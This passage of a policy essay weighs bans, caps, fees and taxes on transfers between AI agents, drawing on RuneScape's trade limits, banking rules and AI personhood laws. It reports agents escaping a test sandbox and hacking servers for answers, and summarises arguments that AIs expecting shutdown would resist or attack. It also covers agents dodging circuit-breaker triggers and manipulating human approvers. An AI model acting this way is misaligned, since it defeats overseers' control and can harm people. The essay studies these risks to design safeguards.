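| Gifts | A user adds money to its wallet | None |
| Taking | It breaks into a server | None |
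| Copying | It starts more copies of itself | Depends on whether the copies count as separate agents |
| Controlling access | It decides which agents get work | None |
| Pooling | Six agents combine their savings | Stops it |

Agents have already taken things without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test got out of their restricted environment, found an internet connection and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which held the test answers (Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*). The agents took the answers from a company rather than another agent, so a transfer ban would not have applied.

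In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that accumulates resources only by taking them. He assumes that anyone can seize everything held by anyone weaker, and that the AI can spend resources to become stronger. For example, suppose 100 people, ranked from weakest to strongest, hold one unit each. The AI gains from overpowering the next person whenever it spends less than the one unit it would seize. If it needs to spend half a unit on each person, it takes all 100 units and has 50 left after subtracting what it spent. If it needs to spend 0.02 units on the first person, 0.04 on the second and so on, the amount reaches one unit at the 50th person and the AI stops there. This AI is limited by the resources it needs to overpower people, so rules on voluntary transfers make no difference to it.

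Gans also found a reason why such an AI might not try to become stronger. If it can do so only by building a second AI that specialises in gathering power, the second AI will be stronger than its maker and have a different goal. It could then take everything its maker has, so the maker does better not to build it. For the same reason, an agent has reason not to hand its resources to a stronger agent with different aims, whether or not a ban exists. But this doesn't apply to an agent making copies that share its goal.

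Copying increases what an agent can do even if it doesn't immediately increase its money. If one agent earns $50 a day after running costs, ten copies can earn $500 a day if there is enough work. A ban that treated the copies as separate agents would stop the original from giving them start-up money or passwords, and stop them from sending back their profits. If the ban treated them as one agent, it would not restrict transfers between them. Either way, the principal could set up ten copies and give each its own budget.

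An agent that controls access to work or data can also become influential without owning much. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, for instance, inequality was higher when an elected agent assigned the puzzles than when a program assigned them at random.

### Unequal growth

Two agents that never deal with each other can still end up with very unequal amounts of money. Suppose each starts with $100, and one agent's money grows by 3 per cent a month and the other's by 5 per cent, perhaps because the second agent uses a better model. After 60 months, the slower agent has $589 and the faster one has $1,868, which is 76 per cent of the total. After 120 months, the faster agent has 91 per cent. Growth rarely stays this steady, since markets fill up and rivals copy what works, but a transfer ban would not slow it.

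In this example, transfers could keep the agents equal. If they split their combined money evenly at the end of each month, each agent's money would grow by 4 per cent a month and reach $1,052 after 60 months. Their total would be $2,104 instead of $2,457, because less of the money would be growing at the higher rate. The agent whose money grows faster has no selfish reason to agree to this, but the agents' principals might require it, and a ban would forbid the transfers.

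### Pooling resources

A ban has its clearest effect when a project is too big for any one agent. If ten agents hold 10 units of compute each and a project needs 60, at least six have to pool their compute. The ban stops them from pooling it directly, but they can get around the ban in several ways.

- One principal may own six of the agents and move the units itself.
- An agent can wait. At 5 per cent a month, 10 units grow to 60 in just over three years.
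- An agent can borrow from a bank or another human lender.
- Six agents can each pay the same cloud provider to run a sixth of the project, if the work can be divided. None of them gives anything to another.

The regulator could treat coordinated payments to the same provider as a transfer, but it would then have to prove that the agents had a joint plan, which is difficult and which a simple ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

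The first of these workarounds also favors large companies. A company with six agents can go ahead with the project, while six companies with one agent each cannot. A ban meant to prevent concentrations of power among agents could therefore make power more concentrated among their owners. Extending the ban to transfers between agents of the same principal would not solve this, because the principal can collect the units from one agent and assign them to another.

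### Fair trades that concentrate wealth

Trade between agents can concentrate wealth even if it favours nobody. Researchers show this with the yard-sale model, in which buyers sometimes pay a little too much and sometimes a little too little, so each trade moves some wealth at random from one party to the other. The amount is a fraction of the poorer party's wealth, because people don't usually risk more than they can afford to lose.

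In an extreme version, two agents start with $100 each, and a coin toss decides who wins each trade. The loser gives the winner an amount equal to 20 per cent of the poorer agent's wealth. After the first trade, one agent has $120 and the other has $80. The next trade moves $16, so the poorer agent ends up with either $96 or $64. The trade is fair because these average $80, which is what the agent had before. But if the agent that lost the first trade wins the second, it has only $96 after one win and one loss.

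A win and a loss together always cost the poorer agent 4 per cent of its money, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If it stays poorer and wins exactly half of the next 100 trades, its $80 shrinks to about $10. A few long winning streaks keep the average at $80, but the typical result is much lower. In a large group that trades this way, one member eventually holds nearly everything.

The effect is much weaker when the mistakes are small. If each trade moves only 0.1 per cent of the poorer agent's wealth, a win and a loss together cost it a millionth of its wealth. It would typically lose half its wealth after about 1.4 million trades. A person who traded once a day would take almost 4,000 years to make that many trades, but an agent that traded 10,000 times a day would take under five months.

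Supporters of a ban could therefore argue, without relying on pooling or collusion, that agents' wealth is less likely to become concentrated by chance if they trade with each other less. But chance can also concentrate wealth when agents trade with people and firms, which the ban would allow. The model also leaves out the usual reason for trade, that both sides benefit. In the version with 20 per cent stakes, an extra gain worth 2 per cent of the poorer agent's wealth in each trade would cancel its typical loss.

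Transfers can also stop wealth from concentrating. Suppose both agents pay 1 per cent of their wealth into a fund after each trade and split the fund equally. If the poorer agent has $10 of the $200 total, it pays in 10 cents and gets back $1. It typically loses about 20 cents from trading, so it recovers. The gain from the fund and the loss from trading balance when the poorer agent has about $33. A ban that stopped agents from running such a fund, or from rescuing each other with gifts, could therefore make wealth less equal.

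One experiment found no sign that trade between language-model agents concentrates wealth. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation in which 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses in a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal. In the longest run, of 26 simulated weeks, wealth became slightly more equal, with its Gini coefficient falling from 0.674 to 0.643. But this was only one run, and the agents may have traded too little for the yard-sale effect to appear. When the researchers gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, the recipients still had 97 per cent of the money about 13 days later, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of such a windfall.

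When Regmi and colleagues increased the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level while wages hardly changed, so wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue. The business owners' extra money came from outside, from tourists, so a ban on transfers between agents would not have stopped it. If the ban had covered wages that one agent paid another, it would have cut off the workers' pay. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so other agents might spend and pay quite differently.

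### Weak agents that become powerful together

A group of agents can become powerful even if none of its members gains much. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "patchwork AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Developers usually expect to build it as a single system they can test before release. A patchwork AGI would instead arise from many specialised agents that divide up work, and it might have no developer.

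Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to analyse the trends by writing code. None of the four could produce the report alone. The researchers expect such networks to grow because the best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will combine cheaper ones. Agents could also hire people for the few jobs they can't do themselves.

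Such a network could become generally capable without anyone noticing, since each agent would look as limited as before. One proposal is to watch for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data.

A ban on payments would hardly affect the agents' work on the financial report. If a customer pays the first agent $40 and it passes on $10 to each of its three helpers, the customer could pay all four directly. Agents with the same principal don't need to pay each other at all. Either way, the agents have to exchange requests, documents and results. Tomašev and colleagues call the ability to communicate and coordinate a "fundamental prerequisite" of such collaboration, and they think shared standards for messages between agents could matter as much as better skills. A ban on sharing information would therefore do far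 more to prevent a patchwork AGI than a ban on payments, but it would also stop the agents from producing the financial report.

Money matters more if the agents have no shared customer or principal. An agent pursuing a goal its principal had not approved could not ask the principal to pay its helpers. To recruit agents that worked for other principals, it would probably have to offer them something, and a ban on payments between agents would make that harder. But it could still hire people, who could put their own agents to work.

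Tomašev and colleagues would let agents trade but control how fast they can combine their abilities. They suggest dividing a market into sections, so that an agent that writes code cannot directly call one that handles sensitive data. Such requests would go through a slow, monitored gateway. If a group of agents took an unusual share of computing power or created new agents very quickly, the market could isolate them and impose strict quotas. These quotas, and the taxes they also propose on excessive accumulation, would apply however the group got its resources, even if it had earned or stolen them.

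### Laws on what an AI system can own

Several US states have passed laws that prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. A legal person is anyone or anything that can have its own rights and duties, such as the right to own property or make contracts. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not under current US law. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022.

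| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law; governor signed it after the 2026 session |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, 94 votes to 2 |
| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Listed as pending in late June 2026 |

The votes in Oklahoma and the list of pending bills come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although the governor had already signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), so the status of some other bills may also be out of date. In September, AI Frontiers still counted only four states with such laws.

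The newer bills are more detailed. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin also list things an AI system may not do, such as own property or hold corporate office.

These laws change little now because AI systems already have no legal rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from granting personhood later. They would also limit accumulation less than they appear to, because they deny an agent ownership but not control. An agent that holds the key to a stablecoin wallet can spend the money whether or not a court considers it the owner. But the agent can't sue a thief or enforce a contract in its own name, so holding a lot of wealth or making large deals is riskier.

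An agent might also avoid the problem by running a company that owns the assets. AI Frontiers points out that the state laws don't address whether something that is not a legal person can run a company. It suggests that lawmakers who fear accumulation could pass a narrower rule, such as banning AI access to bank accounts or the stock market.

In May 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill meant to make such companies easier to set up. It would create a legal category for businesses run by AI (PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026)). The bill defines an "automated company" as one that needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations.

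As of July, Argentina's bill on AI-run companies still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. Reports that agents would own companies overstate what it would allow. An agent could build up wealth inside a company, but a person would remain responsible for its debts. How well this protected the public would depend on the promoter's wealth, since a person with $5,000 cannot pay for $5 million of damage.

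The bill was still in committee in the Senate on 27 September, according to Pessarini (2026) in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*. A committee had resumed the debate in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, the government decided to change the bill after criticism, mainly of the automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026).

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a critic of the bill, asked how anyone could punish an AI agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that an agent that valued its survival or resources would fear bankruptcy and confiscation. On this view, the law can threaten an agent with confiscation only if the agent can own something.

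### The case for letting AI systems own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a much broader argument for AI property. They are mainly concerned with future systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals their owners don't share. Such a system has reason to expect that its owner will switch it off or retrain it, so it has reason to resist. People who expect resistance have reason to act first. Each side then does best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace.

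Threatening the AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise not to switch it off would help only if the AI could rely on people to keep their word. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. People and AIs could then make many small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time, and each side would have a growing stake in peace.

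In one of their examples, people and an AI compete for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Either side would therefore accept any peaceful split that gave it more than 40.

On the same figures, owning property gives the AI less reason to fight. If it can own nothing and gets nothing it values from peace, fighting is better even with a 10 per cent chance of victory, because that chance is worth 8. If it securely owns 50, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. If it also expects future trade to bring it another 20, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent.

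Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with property rights could use its property to become strong enough to win a war against people. They argue that rights would increase the danger only if the AI started out strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to win without heavy losses. It would then have to use its rights to become so much stronger that it had little to fear from war and little to gain from trade. In their model, refusing this AI rights would lead to conflict anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict and make it more damaging. They also point out that a capable AI without rights could still gain power by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet.

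They expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than many people think. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour by designing drugs and needs an hour to repair its servers, while a human technician needs ten hours and charges $300 for the job. The AI still comes out $700 ahead by hiring the technician. But trade stops being worthwhile if keeping people alive uses energy or land that is worth more to the AI than their work.

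Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's property to prevent it from becoming too strong. The AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or spend its money on weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation could help the AI escape control, even if no harm had occurred yet. These rules would restrict what an AI may do with its wealth instead of whom it may trade with.

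There are several good replies to their argument:

- An AI may get some of what it values without owning anything. If its goals partly match its owner's, peace might be worth 30 to it instead of nothing. It would then need a 37.5 per cent chance of winning before an attack made sense.
- Rights don't guarantee peace. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, each side might still attack if it expected the other to do so.
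- A delay may favour the AI. If its chance of winning rises from 30 to 90 per cent while it gathers wealth, people would have been safer facing the conflict early. Salib and Goldstein reply that people can also use the time to build better defences.
- The agents that care most about money may end up with most of it, as Pearson warns.
- Large numbers of copies could gain undue influence together, even if each owned little. AI Frontiers raises this concern mainly about voting, which Salib and Goldstein's three rights do not include.

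The argument is strongest for an AI that has its own long-term goals, can seriously threaten people and would gain nothing from continued peace. It applies much less to a purchasing agent that a company can easily switch off.

A ban on transfers between agents would be compatible with most of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because the trades they rely on are between AI systems and people. An AI could still own computing power, sell vaccine designs to a hospital and pay technicians, but it could not combine its resources with those of other AI systems. The ban would, however, remove some of what the AI gains from peace. If trade was worth 20 to the AI and a quarter of that came from other agents, the ban would lower the chance of winning at which an attack becomes worthwhile from 87.5 to 81.25 per cent. But pooling resources with other agents might raise the AI's chance of winning by more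 than those 6.25 percentage points, in which case the ban would make an attack less likely.

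## Would caps, rate limits or taxes work better than a ban?

A limit usually works better than a ban for money and computing power, because it slows down an agent that is gathering resources while letting most ordinary trade continue. A limit does little to prevent harm from sharing a password or a rival's secret bid, since a single transfer is enough. Limits also have to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, because one owner can run any number of agents.

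### How a rate limit works

Engineers often build a rate limit as a token bucket. Each agent has a bucket that holds at most B tokens and starts full. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, and any that don't fit are discarded. Sending a dollar uses one token, so an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In a period of length t, the agent can send at most B + rt dollars, which is a full bucket plus the tokens that arrive during the period.

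If the bucket size B is $100 and the refill rate r is $10 a day, an agent can send at most 100 + 10 × 30 = $400 over 30 days. The bucket size sets the largest single payment, and the refill rate limits the long-run flow. If B were only $20, the bidder in the holiday-room auction could not send its $50 side payment at once. It could still pay $20 immediately and the rest over the next three days, so the limit would stop only rings whose members don't trust each other to finish paying.

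A simpler design resets the allowance at fixed times, but an agent allowed $100 a day could then send $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. A token bucket with the same daily rate would let through only about $100 in those few minutes.

### Counting by owner

If each agent has its own bucket, an owner who registers 1,000 agents can move $400,000 in 30 days instead of $400. New identities can cost almost nothing. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. At that average of about 88 agents per person, a $400 limit becomes about $35,000. All of an owner's agents therefore need to share one bucket, which requires a way to tie each agent to its owner.

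A limit on sending doesn't prevent pooling. If 1,000 agents with different owners stay within the limit but each send $400 to the same agent, that agent collects $400,000. A limit on receiving would stop this but wouldn't keep a rich owner from paying 1,000 accomplices $400 each, so a regulator worried about both would have to limit sending and receiving.

Limits on receiving hurt successful sellers. If a data firm could receive only $400 a month, a single customer who spent $100 a day would use up the limit in four days. One solution is to limit only gifts and trades in which one side gives much more than it gets, but then somebody has to decide what everything is worth.

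### Three years of capped trade in RuneScape

The studio Jagex imposed a limit of this kind on players of its online game RuneScape, who earn coins and items by doing tasks in the game. By 2007, gold sellers were using bots, programs that play automatically, to collect coins and sell them for real money. To deliver the coins, a seller had to give them to the customer in the game for nothing, or for something worthless.

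Jagex kept trade but blocked very unequal trades. In December 2007, Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* announced that a player could gain or lose at most 3,000 coins' worth through trade every 15 minutes. Players could still swap an item worth 15,000 coins for one worth 17,000, but not a valuable party hat for a bucket. The limit applied at once to certain accounts, mostly new ones, and to everyone from January 2008.

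The limit covered gains as well as losses, so splitting coins among many accounts didn't help gold sellers much. A customer who bought 10 million coins could receive at most 288,000 a day, and would have had to trade around the clock for about 35 days, however many accounts the seller used. The customer could open many accounts too, but could combine the coins only at the same slow rate.

Jagex soon gave established players a higher limit on unbalanced trades. On members' servers, Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* tied the limit to the points a player had earned by completing quests. The limit rose from 3,000 coins for 50 points or fewer to 30,000 for 200 or more, and the lower of the two players' limits applied to each trade. In September 2008, Jagex's *Trade margin increase* raised the range to between 5,000 and 60,000 coins. A gold seller whose accounts kept getting banned would have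 had to repeat the quests on each new account to regain a higher limit.

The cap also forced Jagex to close every other way of handing over coins. A player could lose a duel on purpose, drop coins for someone else to pick up, or die and leave them behind. Jagex changed the duels and shops, hid most dropped items from other players, and put dead players' belongings in gravestones that nobody else could loot. It also ended open fighting in the Wilderness, where winners had taken the losers' possessions. The game designer Raph Koster argued in *Does trading suck?* that blocking such transfers completely would mean removing healing, group play and every other form of help between players. Jagex didn't go that far, and it built new systems that let players help each other train and share what they won together.

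The definition of an unequal trade relied on official prices, which were sometimes wrong. RSBandB Informer's *Junk Trading and the Economy* (2010) describes how players got around them. Suppose a hat had an official price of 100 million coins but players would pay 130 million. The seller would add unwanted items ("junk") officially worth 30 million, the buyer would pay 130 million, and the trade would count as equal. In Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, co-founder Andrew Gower welcomed junk trading and said it didn't allow gold selling. That was probably because a customer would have needed junk officially worth 30 million coins to get 30 million coins. AI agents could get around such a rule much more easily, because they often trade data, code and advice that have no official price, so an agent could claim that a page of text was worth $10,000.

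### What happened to the bots and the players

A year after the change, Gower wrote that bots, gold selling and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had ever seen. But the cap also stopped honest players from giving friends large presents. Jagex had conceded in *A Word About Our Updates* that the cap would be "tough for law-abiding players" and that the company would gain neither money nor members from it.

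In December 2010, Jagex asked players whether to bring back free trade and Wilderness fighting. Jagex warned in *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* that cheating would become a bigger problem. More than 91 per cent of 1.2 million votes were in favour, according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). Players voted on the two changes together, so the result doesn't show how many objected to the trade cap itself. Lead designer Mark Ogilvie told Massively (2011), a games news site, that it was now safe to lift the restrictions because Jagex could find bots and seize their coins much faster.

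This proved too optimistic. Later in 2011, Jagex admitted in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that "the war is not going in our favour". That October, it released new anti-bot software and banned 1.5 million accounts in a day. Jagex estimated that the software disabled 98 per cent of bots, according to PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*. Activity in the game fell by 60 per cent, which suggests that bots had accounted for much of it.

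The following month, Jagex brought back a narrower limit. Chief executive Mark Gerhard explained in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* that new free accounts could give away only 25,000 coins a day but could receive any amount. The limit targeted disposable accounts that collected coins and passed them on. Friends could still help a new player, and paying for a subscription removed the limit permanently.

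Charging for an identity may not deter cheats, however. According to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012), about 150,000 of the accounts banned in October had paid subscriptions, and losing them cost Jagex $750,000 a month. The bots' owners were therefore willing to pay about $5 a month per account, or to charge it to someone else, since Gower said many gold sellers used stolen credit cards. To deter cheats, a fee for registering an AI agent would similarly have to exceed what the extra identity was worth to its owner.

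Nearly all of this evidence comes from Jagex, which had a reason to defend its decisions, and bot software may have improved between 2007 and 2011. But Jagex admitted that it was losing to bots after it lifted the cap, which makes its earlier claim of success more believable. The cap seems to have worked, though it hurt honest players badly, and better detection later allowed Jagex to restrict far fewer of them.

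A separate version of the game still restricts trading by new free accounts. According to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Grand Exchange*, these players cannot sell certain common items on the game's exchange until they have played for 20 hours and met two other requirements. Jagex catches many bots before they reach that point. A marketplace for AI agents could likewise give each new owner a low transfer limit and raise it after a period of honest trading.

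### Limits between a bank and its affiliates

US banking law has long capped transfers between a bank and its affiliates, which are companies under common control with it, such as another business of the same parent. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002) explains that a bank's "covered transactions" with any one affiliate may not exceed 10 per cent of the bank's capital and surplus (roughly the funds it has to absorb losses), and those with all affiliates together may not exceed 20 per cent. Covered transactions include loans to affiliates, investments in their shares and purchases of their assets.

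A bank with $1 billion in capital and surplus can therefore have up to $100 million outstanding with one affiliate and $200 million with all of them. Without the second limit, the group could create 20 affiliates and move $2 billion. A deal with an outsider also counts towards the limits if the proceeds go to an affiliate, according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *12 USC 371c*. A limit on AI agents would need a similar provision. Otherwise, a ring could pay its members through an agent outside the auction.

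Limits on a bank's dealings with the rest of its group are meant to protect the bank and keep it from passing on its federal subsidy. They are less suited to preventing accumulation, because the allowance grows with the giver's wealth. Under a 10 per cent rule, an agent with $1 million could send a partner $100,000, while an agent with $1,000 could send only $100.

The banking rule is also a reason to limit some transfers between agents with the same principal, even though banning such transfers would generally do more harm than good. When a bank props up an affiliate, its depositors and their public insurer can lose money. If a company runs one agent that holds customers' deposits and another that trades shares, those customers, like the bank's depositors, have an interest in limiting what the first agent can lend the second.

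### Cash reports and the crime of splitting

A reporting threshold allows payments of any size but makes large ones visible. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Splitting a deposit to avoid a report, for example by depositing $9,000 on each of five days, is a separate federal crime known as structuring, even if the depositor earned the money legally. Banks must also report certain suspicious transactions starting at $2,000 or $5,000, so a customer who always stays just below $10,000 may still attract attention.

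Structuring is a crime only if the person intends to evade the reporting rule. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is the day's takings commits no crime. This test would be harder to apply to AI agents. If an agent's $50 payment fails because of a $20 limit, the agent may try three smaller payments, even though neither its principal nor its developer meant to evade the limit. A payment system should therefore add up an owner's transfers automatically instead of relying on proof of intent.

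Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The $10,000 cash threshold dates from 1970, when that sum was worth more than $80,000 in today's money, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). Banks now must report many transactions that would once have been far too small to report. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the Treasury's financial crime agency that the agency had not updated the thresholds. A Senate bill would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

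A dollar limit on computing power would loosen as computing became cheaper. If the price halved every year, a $10,000 limit would allow eight times as much computing after three years. A regulator that wanted to limit what agents could do with their computing power would have to count chip-hours or operations, and adjust for faster chips and more efficient software.

### How low a cap must be to stop collusion

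A cap on payments between rivals may fail even when it is well below what they would like to pay. In the earlier example of two sellers, customers pay up to $10, and the sellers' costs are $2 and $6. If their discount factor is 0.6, a ban on payments prevents them from colluding. Without a ban, they can collude if the cheaper seller serves every customer and pays the other at least $1.60 per customer to stay out.

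A cap of $1 per customer would rule out that fee, but the sellers could combine a smaller payment with a share of the market. The cheaper seller could give up a fifth of the customers and pay the other seller 80 cents for each customer in the market. The other seller would earn $4 on a fifth of the customers, or an average of 80 cents per customer across the whole market, and the payment would bring this to the $1.60 it needs. The cheaper seller would earn 8 × 0.8 − 0.8 = $5.60 per customer. If it cheated, it would earn $8 for one day and $4 a day from then on, which is also worth 8 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = $5.60. Both sellers would be just willing to collude, so the cap has to be below 80 cents to stop them.

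A regulator is unlikely to know costs and patience well enough to choose that number. In the holiday-room auction, even a very low cap could fail. The second user would lose anyway and get nothing, so a purely self-interested assistant would stand aside for $1. People often refuse such small offers, as bidders in the Bonn experiment did, but an agent might not. A ban makes more sense than a cap for bidders in the same auction, since they rarely have an honest reason to pay each other.

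### A small fee on every transfer

The economist James Broughel argues for a small fee per transaction, which compute providers and payment companies would collect. He compares AI agents to email spam. Sending ten million messages costs a spammer almost nothing, but a fee of a penny per message would raise that to $100,000. Email has no central point for collecting such a fee, whereas agents' transactions already pass through companies that send bills. Broughel expects the fee to be trivial at normal volumes and prohibitive at the volumes that abuse requires.

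A flat fee on each transfer would work well against agents that flood a market with offers or constantly test its defences. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, suggests tiny taxes on interactions between agents to discourage aggressive haggling and rapid automated requests, though it acknowledges that such taxes have risks. But a flat fee falls mainly on agents that make many small purchases. A penny per transfer would double the retailer's bill for price figures and cost the bidding ring almost nothing.

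Combining a fee with a cap makes it more expensive to split a payment into small transfers, but not by much. Under a $1 cap, the ring needs 50 transfers, so a one-cent fee on each adds only 50 cents to the cost. The two bidders gain $100 from colluding, so the fee would have to reach $2 per transfer to wipe out the gain. A fee that high would also make it impossible to buy a price figure for one cent.

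A percentage tax is easier on small purchases, and rounding can exempt them entirely. Old School RuneScape, the version of the game with the probation rule, takes 2 per cent of most sales on its exchange. It rounds the tax down to a whole coin, so items that sell for less than 50 coins are exempt. The tax is capped at 5 million coins per item, which is only half a per cent of a billion-coin sale. Jagex uses the tax mainly to take coins out of the game and support the prices of certain items.

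A better-targeted fee would depend on the harm an agent does. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search. If an agent adds text that mostly repeats what is already there, it makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. A high fee could apply to text that is 95 per cent redundant, and a low one to new, verifiable information. They point out that someone would first have to estimate the value of the information, and that repetition is sometimes useful.

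Some agents would escape such a fee. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson admit a similar gap in their proposal to make untethered agents hold capital they could lose, because agents could still rely on private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency. Broughel replies that people also evade financial rules with false identities and shell companies, and that such a regime should be judged on whether it improves behaviour at the margin. That is a fair defence of a fee meant to reduce nuisance, where deterring nine offenders out of ten helps, but a weaker defence of a fee meant to stop a dangerous agent, because the one that escapes may do most of the damage.

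### Taxes on what agents hold

Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both suggest a tax on holdings, which deals with accumulation more directly. Whether the tax stops accumulation or only slows it depends on how the tax rate compares with the growth rate of the agent's holdings.

Suppose an agent's money grows by 5 per cent a month, and the tax takes a share τ of everything above $1,000 at the end of each month. An agent that starts the month with W dollars ends it with (1 − τ) × 1.05W + 1,000τ. Its wealth levels off only if (1 − τ) × 1.05 is less than 1, which requires a tax of more than about 4.8 per cent a month. At 10 per cent, it levels off at about $1,818. At 2 per cent, a very rich agent's wealth still grows by about 2.9 per cent a month. A tax that is too low therefore only delays accumulation, and the rate must be higher for agents whose money grows faster.

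An owner could avoid the tax by dividing $10,000 among ten agents, so this tax also has to be based on the owner's total across all agents. Reid and colleagues think taxes, caps and redistribution are most practical for what the market's own systems record, such as reputation scores. Money and computing power outside the market are harder to tax, cap or redistribute.

Quotas can protect a shared resource without measuring anyone's total wealth. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company gives its agents a shared daily allowance for using an outside service. Each agent has reason to use as much as its own task can benefit from, so together they exhaust the allowance early and all of them stall. A quota for each agent would prevent this, as long as idle agents could release what they didn't need. If the agents belong to different companies, voluntary restraint doesn't work well, because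 agents that hold back are at a disadvantage. Old School RuneScape similarly limits how much of each item a player can buy on its exchange every four hours, but it doesn't limit selling.

### Circuit breakers and hidden triggers

A circuit breaker restricts agents only when something unusual happens. Tomašev and colleagues would place agents in a sandbox market whose operators define, monitor and control every connection to the outside. The breaker would trip if transactions between agents rose suddenly, a group took an unusual share of resources, or many new tools appeared at once. It would first raise costs or impose rate limits on the fastest agents or on one part of the market. If that failed, it could pause all but essential activity until someone had identified the cause.

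This spares honest agents most of the burden of a permanent limit. However, agents that know the trigger can stay just below it. Both Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. therefore recommend keeping triggers secret. If a breaker acts at 200 transfers a minute, agents that know this can safely make 199. If they know only that the trigger is between 100 and 200, they have to stay below 100 to be safe. But secrecy also means an honest seller can't tell whether a busy day will get its agent suspended.

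Reid and colleagues also suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. They describe a market in which thousands of shoppers' agents switch to the cheapest energy supplier at the same moment. The supplier raises its price, the agents all switch to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. A delay would slow the cycle and give people time to respond, but it would hardly affect a bidding ring, which can settle its debts days after the auction.

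Human approval is too slow for thousands of small payments. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its actions. A rate limit on approval requests would prevent it from overwhelming them, but not from manipulating them.

### When one transfer is enough

Limits on amounts work best when harm builds up gradually and someone can see it happening.

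| Harm | Most suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling of money or compute | Rate limit on what each owner receives | Also restricts popular sellers |
| Accumulation by any route | Tax on holdings above a threshold | Fails if the rate is below the agent's growth |
| Floods of offers or requests | Small fee per transaction | Burdens honest trade in very cheap goods |
| Sudden surges across a market | Circuit breaker or delay | Also halts honest surges |
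| Side payments between rival bidders | Ban during the auction | Rivals can use favours or subcontracts instead |
| Shared passwords and keys | Narrow, short-lived permissions | Long-running agents need frequent renewals |
| Private bids and pricing plans | Ban on sharing them with rivals | Depends on who can read the messages |

Limiting the number of credentials an agent may pass on does little to limit losses. If a key lets its holder withdraw $10,000 a day, an agent that may share only one key a month can still expose $300,000 over 30 days. A rate limit on the account the key opens works better. If the account has a withdrawal allowance of up to $100 that refills at $10 a day, a thief could take at most $400 in 30 days, however many agents had copies of the key.

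Narrow permissions, like the token for a single hotel booking, work similarly. Reid and colleagues recommend that the system check permission again at every sensitive step, not only at the start of a task. Permissions that expire quickly also limit damage, but they suit agents on short errands better than agents that run for months.

Sharing some secrets has to be banned rather than limited, because nobody can meter how an agent uses them afterwards. Once a bidder's agent knows that its rival will offer $84,000 for a contract, it can use that figure without logging in to anything or moving any money, so no allowance above zero would protect the auction.

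## Who could enforce limits on transfers?

A company can already enforce limits on transfers among its own agents, and a marketplace can enforce them on the deals it hosts. Banks, card networks and cloud providers can each block one kind of transfer but see little of the others. Nobody can reliably enforce limits on an agent that runs on a private computer, pays in cryptocurrency and has no identifiable owner.

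| Where the limit applies | Money | Compute | Credentials | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's training and instructions | Agent can refuse, but unreliably | Same | Same | Same |
| The organisation that runs the agent | Accounts it controls | Cloud accounts it controls | Keys it issues | Messages through its own systems |
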